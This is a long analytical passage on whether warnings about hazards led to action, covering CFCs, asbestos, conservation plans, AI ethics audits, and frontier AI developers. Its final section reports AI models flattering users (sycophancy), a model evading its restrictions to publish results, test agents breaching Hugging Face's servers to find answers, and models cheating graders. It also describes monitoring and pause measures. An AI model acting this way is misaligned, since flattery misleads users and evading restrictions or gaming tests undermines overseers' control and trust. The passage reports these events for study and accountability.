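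For CFCs, some substitutes appeared because governments threatened to act. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when it no longer expected strict rules, and resumed it in the mid-1980s, when it expected them again. A government that waits for a substitute before it regulates may therefore wait a long time. The industry's first major replacement for CFCs in refrigerators was a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to restrict it.

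Having only a few producers can make controls easier to negotiate, but it can also make it easier for the producers to resist them. Asbestos companies used their cartels to slow the spread of alternatives. The European Environment Agency describes both asbestos and CFCs as technological "monopolies", yet governments controlled CFCs far more quickly than asbestos.

The cases differ more clearly in what producers could sell once a hazard was controlled. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company had the chemists to develop replacements. General Motors had helped to create leaded petrol, but it had sold its share of the additive business by the time it needed unleaded fuel for its catalytic converters. An asbestos mine has no such alternative. When France banned asbestos, Canada, which mined it, complained to the World Trade Organization and lost. Coal and oil companies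 are in a similar position, except that fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. The British Safety Council's *Climate change learning from the asbestos story* compares the two industries and argues that the energy industry has more money and better political connections than the asbestos companies had.

Differences in enforcement also fit the four outcomes fairly well. Inspectors can test petrol at a refinery, but asbestos dust is harder to police because it is released wherever somebody saws an asbestos board or strips insulation from a pipe. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it and created a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had begun to rise, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers,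 and emissions fell again. The Paris Agreement of 2015, the main climate treaty, lets each country choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing it, and the United States has left the agreement twice.

Those who bear the cost of acting can usually complain immediately. According to the 2001 *Late lessons* volume, the costs of prevention are tangible and often short-term, while the costs of doing nothing are spread more widely and arrive later. Turner Brothers made a profit of almost £9 million in 1965, yet paid the widows of workers with asbestosis as little as £1 a week in compensation. The company had little financial reason to change until its victims could make it pay more.

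These four cases do not prove which explanation is right. Six factors, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and four cases cover at most four of those combinations. Several factors also occur together. For example, an industry with nothing else to sell has more reason to lobby against enforcement. It is easier to use the cases to rule out simple claims, such as that governments act once the science is certain, than to establish a better explanation.

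### When a harm has too many causes

The American asbestos company Johns Manville eventually filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims against it, and Turner Brothers, another asbestos company, arranged in 1994 to pay up to £1 billion. An American court overturned most of a federal asbestos ban in 1991, but American use still fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to under 1,000 by 2018. Lawsuits probably caused much of this decline, but they came too late to protect people who had breathed the dust decades earlier.

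Most victims of pollution cannot bring such a case. In the 1980s, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck wrote about "organised irresponsibility", in which officials, companies and courts all acknowledge a hazard but nobody is held responsible for it. He thought the rules of proof were largely to blame. A court normally asks a victim to show which company caused the injury. That is reasonable when a boiler bursts, but when many companies release the same substance, each can say that the victim might have fallen ill without its contribution.

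Beck's example was a lead crystal factory in the Bavarian town of Altenstadt. Dust containing lead and arsenic fell on the town, and residents suffered from rashes, nausea and headaches. Everybody could see the dust coming from the factory's chimneys. But because three other glassworks nearby emitted the same pollutants, each was considered less guilty, and the judge offered to drop the charges in return for a fine of 10,000 marks.

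Two causes are enough to create this difficulty. Gee and Greenberg report that asbestos alone multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking alone by 10, and both together by more than 50. If a group of people with neither exposure would develop one lung cancer, a similar group of smokers who worked with asbestos would develop more than 50.

- Without the asbestos, the group would have had 10 cancers, so asbestos was necessary for 40 of the 50, or 80%.
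- Without the cigarettes, it would have had 5 cancers, so smoking was necessary for 45 of the 50, or 90%.

Of these cancers, 90% can be attributed to cigarettes and 80% to asbestos. The shares add up to 170% because most of the cancers needed both causes. The asbestos company and the tobacco company can therefore truthfully blame each other's products, and both may avoid liability if a court requires a single cause.

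Legislators and judges can change the rules for proving who caused an injury. In 2002 Britain's highest court considered the cases of workers who had developed mesothelioma after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so under the ordinary rule no employer would have been liable. The court decided that a worker could recover damages from any employer that had wrongly and materially increased the risk.

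Liability rules are even harder to apply to greenhouse gases, because nearly everyone on Earth contributes to the harm. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE over the risk that a melting glacier would flood his home. RWE had produced less than half a percent of the world's industrial emissions, and he asked it to pay the same share of the cost of flood protection. A German court rejected his claim in 2025 because it found the danger to his house too small, but it accepted that a large emitter could be liable in principle.

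Beck's account explains the actions of courts better than those of governments. Nobody could have traced a case of skin cancer to a particular refrigerator, yet governments controlled CFCs faster than any of the other three hazards. They restricted the product and did not need to establish who had caused each illness. Asbestos is also a problem for the theory, because mesothelioma can usually be traced to asbestos, yet Britain waited decades after 1964 to ban it.

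### Counting what happened to conservation plans

These four histories, like the well-known accidents, are prominent because of how they turned out, so they cannot show how often societies ignore a warning. To measure that, a researcher would need to start with a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every chemical that a scientist described as dangerous in 1974, and follow each one to the present.

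The list of hazards studied for years might itself be lopsided. Grandjean, in *Science for precautionary decision-making*, argues that much academic research on environmental hazards concentrates on a few that researchers already know well. The number of papers about a pollutant may therefore reflect scientists' habits more than how dangerous it is compared with others.

Conservation scientists have come closer to measuring how often their research leads to action. They publish conservation assessments, which map species and threats in a region and recommend which places to protect first, so it is possible to check whether anyone followed the advice. In *Knowing but not doing* (2008), Knight and colleagues reviewed the assessments in peer-reviewed journals and surveyed their authors. Two-thirds of the assessments had not led to any conservation action, mainly because most of the researchers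 had never planned for it.

Most of the apparent disagreement between Knight and colleagues' figure of about 33% and a later survey comes from what each team counted. The later survey, *The use, and usefulness, of spatial conservation prioritizations* (Sinclair et al., 2018), asked people online about the plans they had developed. Respondents said that 74% of the plans intended for use had led to action on the ground. These made up 58% of all the plans, and the other 42% were meant to advance the field's methods. If none of that 42% led to action, the share for all plans was 0.58 × 0.74, or 43%.

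The meaning of the gap depends on which papers are counted. A paper that tests a faster way to choose nature reserves has not failed just because nobody created a reserve. The lack of a reserve becomes a problem when researchers justify such papers as help for endangered species, or when a funder who wants reserves pays mainly for research on methods. Both surveys also relied on people's accounts of their own work, and those whose plans succeeded may have been more willing to answer.

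Published papers can make the gap look larger than it is. *An evaluation of important plant areas around the world* examined a scheme that identifies the most valuable sites for wild plants. Only 15% of the written sources reported any conservation measures, but 64% of the people interviewed knew of sites that had entered official protection or some other conservation process. Academics usually write about identifying sites, while charities and officials do the later work and have less reason to publish it. The interviews may overstate progress, because people involved in successful projects were probably more likely to agree to talk. The first percentage counts written sources and the second counts people, so neither gives the share of sites that are protected.

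Inspecting the sites avoids some of these problems. *Extent, characteristics and policy applications of Key Biodiversity Areas* reports on sites especially important for the survival of species. Of 2,995 sites that assessors checked, 48.5% had a management plan, and fewer than half of those plans were comprehensive. Of 2,325 sites with records of what people were doing, 36.4% had substantial conservation measures under way. Counting plans would therefore overstate how much conservation work was under way.

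Counts of conservation action can also overstate how much is being done. According to *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, at least 59% of threatened species in the best-studied animal groups have some recorded conservation action. The most common entry is that the species may live inside a protected area, which an assessor can establish by overlaying a map of the species' range on a map of protected areas. That entry doesn't show how much help, if any, the species receives.

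Researchers disagree about how to close the gap. Knight and colleagues wanted scientists to take their research questions from land managers, and universities to reward academics for helping put their recommendations into practice. *Navigating the space between research and implementation in conservation* (2016) rejects the assumption that managers mainly lack information, because scientists and local people may also want different things from the same land. *Conservation is becoming more evidence-based* (Christie, 2026) reports tentative signs that more conservationists know about evidence-based practice, and possibly that more use it.

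Much less is known about whether the plans helped any animals or plants. McIntosh, Chapman and colleagues (2018), in *Absence of evidence for the conservation outcomes of systematic conservation planning*, searched journals, databases and organisations' websites for evaluations of systematic conservation plans, which can take years and cost millions of dollars. They started with about 10,000 articles and read 1,209 in full. Only 43 reported outcomes, and three used methods rigorous enough to include. The three covered the Gulf of California, the island of Réunion, and land owned by an American charity.

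Most of the 10,000 articles never set out to evaluate a plan, so three studies out of that total is not a success rate. McIntosh and colleagues stress that planning may well work and that hardly anyone has checked. Checking matters because a government can create a park without protecting much. Before systematic planning, governments put most protected areas on steep or infertile land that farmers did not want. Anyone judging by the number of new parks would have counted every one as a success, even though much of the forest on that land would have survived anyway.

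## Whether model cards, audits and ethics principles changed AI products

Outsiders can seldom see whether a company changed an AI product after someone described its risks, so the evidence about AI ethics consists mostly of interviews and counts of documents. An audit of facial analysis software is an exception, because one of its two authors helped test the same companies' products again about fifteen months later.

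### Eighty-four sets of principles

Between 2016 and 2019, companies, governments and professional bodies published many statements on how people should develop AI. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) identified 84 of them. Transparency appeared in 73 and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84, and the same word often meant different things in different documents.

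Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that AI ethics principles copied the form of medical ethics without the institutions that make it work. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty of care. They have a long professional tradition, tested methods for applying principles to decisions, and licensing boards that can bar them from practising. AI developers had none of these. A developer who ignored a fairness principle to meet a deadline would probably face no penalty, and might not agree with colleagues about what fairness required. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

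McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical decisions to make, and showed some of them the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. They found no evidence that seeing the code changed their decisions. Reading a code once is a weak intervention, though, and the experiment could not test what happens when an employer enforces one.

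Google's AI principles influenced what it sold, at least for a time. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. In February 2025 it deleted the list of uses it had promised not to pursue, including weapons, and nobody outside the company could stop it. Employees had forced the Maven decision before the principles existed, so their protest may have mattered more than the principles.

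### The staff responsible for ethics

Some companies hired people to put their principles into practice. Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed such staff in Silicon Valley for *Owning Ethics* (2019) and called them "ethics owners". They described three beliefs that limited what these people could do: engineers trusted themselves to work out what was right, they preferred problems that a tool or checklist could solve, and everyone assumed that ethical choices had to make commercial sense. An ethics owner could therefore get a new checklist adopted fairly easily, but would struggle to argue that the company should give up a profitable product.

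Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) reported similar difficulties in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Companies rewarded teams for launching products and improving figures such as user numbers. If a reviewer asked for a two-week delay to test a photo app on darker skin, the product manager could say exactly how many sign-ups the company would lose, but the reviewer could not say how many people the delay would spare from harm. Frequent reorganisations made this worse, because a reviewer who had spent months winning a manager's trust might have to start again with someone else. Ali and colleagues found gaps between company policy and practice, and between practice and results, which are Bromley and Powell's two kinds of decoupling.

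They also found that people who raised ethical problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

These interviews are now dated, since companies have reorganised many of the teams and AI has become a far larger business. There is less recent evidence about the authority of ethics staff, and it doesn't suggest a great change. In 2026, Kroll and colleagues still described safety reviewers who cannot veto a release. Interviews are also biased towards frustration, because a reviewer remembers the launch that went ahead over her objections but may forget the small fault that an engineer fixed after a brief chat.

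### Half a million model cards

Model cards were meant to make ethical review more concrete. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed them in 2019 and wanted each card to show how well the model worked for different groups of people. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, gives its users a template for writing one.

For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all the cards on the site in July 2024. They searched each card for sections on topics such as risks, limitations, bias or misuse, and used a language model to extract the risks developers described.

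| Cards on Hugging Face, July 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| Cards with a section on risks | 64,116 | 14% |
| Cards whose section described a risk | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| Cards kept after removing copied sections | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Most of the risk sections contained no substantive information. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left the template's request for information in place without answering it. Exact duplicates made up 96% of the risk sections.

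Copying another model's risk section is sometimes reasonable. Many developers upload slightly adjusted versions of other people's models, which probably share the originals' faults, so repeating the original warnings is better than omitting them. But the adjustment may create new problems. If a developer retrains a general chatbot to answer medical questions and copies its old risk section, readers won't learn how often the new version recommends the wrong dose.

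Risk sections in model cards seem to have become slightly less common. In an October 2022 collection of about 32,000 cards, 17% had a risk section and 1.0% had one with original text. Two years later, the figures were 14% and 0.6%. Rao and colleagues suspect the percentages fell because more developers were building on existing models and reusing their cards. The number of original risk sections still rose from 322 to 2,672.

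These percentages give every model equal weight, however many people use it. Many models on Hugging Face are experiments or student projects, where a missing warning hardly matters. Counting downloads instead of models would give a better idea of how often users go without a warning.

Rao and colleagues also compared the risks developers described with those in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from research papers, and with harms in the AI Incident Database.

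| Type of harm | Developers' cards | Researchers' lists | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| False or misleading information | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The other risks on the cards concerned discrimination and offensive content (44%) or technical failures (37%). Developers can find both kinds by testing a model, but they can't easily test how criminals will use it. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents. One developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces". Criminals have used fake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars, but no one could have learned from the warning how to prevent that.

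The incident figures come from news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a fake video of a politician than a gradual loss of jobs. The low share of social and economic harm among incidents is therefore poor evidence that researchers worry too much about such harm.

This evidence does not show whether a card ever changed a model. Liang and colleagues (2024), whose collection supplied the 2022 figures, came closest to testing the effect of cards. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads then tended to rise. The cards may have helped people choose a suitable model, but they may also have made the models look more trustworthy without making them safer.

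### Naming the companies

Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. The photographs used to train such software often showed mostly men and mostly people with light skin. For the test, Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin type.

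All three products gave correct answers between 88% and 94% of the time overall, but their error rates differed widely by skin tone and gender. They were wrong at most 0.8% of the time for men with lighter skin, compared with 20.8% to 34.7% of the time for women with darker skin.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies before publishing them. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

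| Company | In the first audit? | Errors for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Errors for everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Among the 271 photographs of darker-skinned women, IBM's mistakes fell from 94 to 46. Amazon's software made about 85, nearly as many as the worst products had made in 2017.

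The comparison suggests that the audit caused much of the improvement. If facial analysis had been getting better everywhere, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. However, nobody tested their products in 2017, so they may have improved from an even worse start. Five companies are also too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause, and Microsoft might have fixed the problem without the audit.

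The retest also gave customers an independent check on IBM's own figure. IBM had announced an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own test, roughly a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM used different photographs and settings, so it may have reported its result honestly, but customers who saw only that result would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Amazon objected that the follow-up tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and not facial recognition, which tries to identify a person. It also said that the test had used an outdated version of its product. The first objection was correct, and it also applies to the improvements. A program that has learned to recognise darker-skinned women as women may still confuse one of them with another. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported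 tests of 189 recognition algorithms. When the software compared pairs of photographs, false matches were more frequent for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

A false match can do far more damage than a wrong guess about gender. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph with a shoplifter. The software did not come from any of the five companies in the audits. When the city settled his lawsuit in 2024, its police agreed not to arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result, which protects people even if the software does not change.

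Greater accuracy can also make a product more useful for purposes that its critics oppose. Some people who cited Gender Shades wanted police to stop using facial recognition, rather than get a better version. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general facial recognition business and Amazon barred police from using its software for a year. Microsoft said it did not sell the technology to American police and would not until there was a national law governing it. The protests were probably the more immediate cause of these decisions. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but Amazon had kept police as customers for more than a year after the follow-up audit named it.

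In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features that guessed gender, age and emotion as part of a new internal standard for responsible AI. A company document can evidently change a product when product teams have to follow it.

### New York's audits of hiring software

The Gender Shades audit had no legal force. New York City tried to make audits compulsory with Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023 to software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Mayuga (2025), who then ran the department that enforces the law, told the City Council in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce* that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

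The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group. If the software passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is their 40% pass rate divided by the men's 50%, or 0.8. US officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 every year and comply. Under the city's guidance, employers need not act on the result, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out.

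Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. They often failed to find either document in the thirty minutes allowed per employer, even after clicking through well over a dozen pages.

Many of the 373 employers without audits may not have used hiring software at all, and others may have decided that the law didn't apply to how they used it. The law covers software that an employer relies on more than any other factor, or uses to overrule a human decision. Two companies can therefore rent the same program when only one of them needs an audit. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used software in a way that the law covers, but only 9% if 200 did. Wright and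 colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell which employers without audits are breaking the law.

There is some evidence that companies hide audit results. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the software. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, so a lawyer might well advise a client to risk the fine. This resembles the strategic ignorance described earlier, except that the company knows the results and withholds them.

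The audits that did appear are hard to trust. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386, but their 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 9-in-386 chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from counting ratios in one study and audits in the other.

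Missing information about applicants' sex or ethnicity can also hide a low ratio. Suppose software passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9, and rejects 20 more applicants who did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the pass rate for women would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that these applicants all belonged to the group in question and the software had rejected them. The figure was 28% when they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

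Some auditors used invented test data, which the law allows when an employer has too few records of real applicants. At least one used scores from a random number generator. Random scores don't systematically favour any group, so auditing them cannot show whether the software does. Another auditor announced whether each tool had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which one had failed.

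New York City did little to check whether companies complied with its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies. The city relied mostly on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff tested its hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department.

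The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. Under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, it has gained money and staff, including a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale also reports that the department announced a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay in September 2026. It could presumably pursue an employer over hiring software just as vigorously, but Gerchick and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144.

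The law did change some behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York, though it still used it elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers discuss whether they need the software. Applicants for those New York jobs no longer face a biased program, but they may instead face a biased recruiter, whom no law requires anyone to audit.

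Since January 2026, Illinois has instead prohibited the use of AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). New York State also wrote liability for discriminatory effects into its human rights law in December 2025, although its courts had largely accepted such claims already. An employer that sees a low ratio now has a clearer reason to replace the software, but also to keep the ratio secret unless the city makes publication hard to avoid.

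### Why one audit led to better software

Buolamwini and Gebru chose which products to test, which photographs to use and when to publish, and the companies could not withhold the results. Under Local Law 144, the employer decides whether it needs an audit, hires the auditor and posts the report. Model card authors have even more freedom because they can leave the risk section blank.

Gender Shades also reached the people who could fix the fault, since Microsoft's engineers could retrain the company's software. By contrast, a New York employer usually rents its hiring software from another company and may not have access to the data needed to examine it. The employer can complain or change suppliers, but it cannot correct the program.

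It was not enough for an audit to be independent and to name the company. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS met both conditions, but the developer could dispute its measure of fairness, and courts kept using the program. Gender Shades found errors that nobody could seriously defend, such as classifying a woman as a man. Buolamwini and Gebru had also tested three rival products on the same photographs, so customers could see which company's product performed worst.

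Commercial interests probably mattered as much as any of this. Fixing the fault served those interests because more accurate software is easier to sell. Delaying a product at the request of ethics staff, or cooperating with an auditor whose findings could support a lawsuit, goes against them. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii improved their software within months, but Amazon went on supplying facial recognition to police until the protests of 2020.

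## Whether frontier AI developers acted on the risks they documented

OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced AI models, have published a great deal about the dangers of their products. Since 2025 they have also described several occasions when staff had to decide whether to release a model, stop a test or restart it. These accounts contain more dates and decisions than outsiders usually see, but the companies wrote most of them and could choose what to leave out.

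### An update that felt slightly off

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and that the company's published description of how its models should behave discourages it. Its researchers were also studying users' emotional reliance on the chatbot. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

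Before the launch, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of this. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried the update liked it, so the company released it. OpenAI later called the decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Approval from more users was therefore weak evidence that the model had not become too agreeable.

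OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release even when users rated the model well. Its system card for GPT-5, published that August, reported that sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users than with the latest GPT-4o, and 75% less common among paying users. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but they suggest that the company worked on the problem. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many customers complained that it restored GPT-4o for subscribers within days.

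People disagree about why OpenAI released the update. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025) attributes the release to competition for market share, which it argues pushes the company to rush past conflicting test results. It also quotes Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, who considers the release an honest technical mistake by a company that cares more about useful answers than about keeping people online. OpenAI's account doesn't settle the question because it mentions neither a deadline nor a rival.

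### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's policy set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous ability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which described this as a temporary pause in training more powerful models.

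A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. The main reason Anthropic gives in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that the danger depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research.

Whether Anthropic's argument is right depends on how its rivals would respond if it stopped. Suppose three companies each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of six. If one stops, the total falls to four. It returns to six only if the other two add two more points between them, perhaps because they no longer have a careful competitor to match. The argument holds only if the effect is at least that large, and Anthropic hasn't measured it. Any other developer could use the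 same argument to justify continuing.

Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the new version gives further reasons, including that tests had not produced the clear results the policy relied on. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies end, which makes it hard to study AI risks before acting on them.

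Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the requirements for later levels on its own. For example, stopping the most capable government hackers from stealing a model would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

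Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies.

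The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether development goes ahead. If their argument relies heavily on the risks that rivals already create, the board and a separate trust must also approve it.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke a commitment. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. One person's memory of private conversations is limited evidence, but the commitment was public. By Anthropic's account, no careful developer had yet paused while others continued, so the company withdrew the commitment before facing the situation it feared.

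The policy has kept changing. Anthropic issued version 3.1 in April, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but anyone checking whether a model has crossed one now has to find out which version applied at the time.

### A pause that worked for one model

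In the spring of 2026, some OpenAI staff were using an unreleased model that could work on a problem for a very long time. It had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. Instead, it spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and published the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

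OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company then paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When staff replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

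This is a fairly complete example of a developer finding a risk, stopping, changing the system and checking the result. OpenAI's staff could see the problem and had the power to pause the model, and no customer was waiting for it. But the company published the account on 20 July 2026, the same day it discovered evidence linking some of its other models to an attack on Hugging Face.

### Four chances to stop a test

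The attack arose from an OpenAI test of how well AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to released products to measure what the models could do without them. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet and no contact with one another.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents looking for the answers to a test gained access to 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had seen signs of trouble earlier.

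| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
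| 5 July | Agents had overwhelmed an internal service and taken control of it | Responders took it offline, closed the weaknesses they had found, and let the tests resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The May observation never reached the people who needed it. The June alert reached responders, who understood that agents in the test were using the message board but let the test continue. OpenAI has since said it is setting clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests this was not clear enough in June.

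In early July, responders repaired the weaknesses but did not deal with the behaviour that had exposed them. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. NASA had similarly repaired the shuttle's joints and flown again without removing the cause of the damage. But OpenAI's staff had much less time to get used to the problem, with about six weeks between the first observation and the attack.

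Part of the cause was visible in the test results. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Models that rarely gave up were working on problems that may have had no solution. Some training had also rewarded models for similar cheating because the grading software did not detect it.

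OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in much of their training and internal use, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but staff improved the system after the attack, when they knew what to look for.

### What OpenAI had written about the hazard

OpenAI had described a smaller event of this kind almost two years earlier, in its September 2024 system card for the o1 models. During a hacking test, the target failed to start because of a fault. The model went outside the intended task, gained access to the system that ran the tests, and got the answer from there. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless in that case, but wrote that the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible, and connected this with long-standing theories about AI systems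 seeking power.

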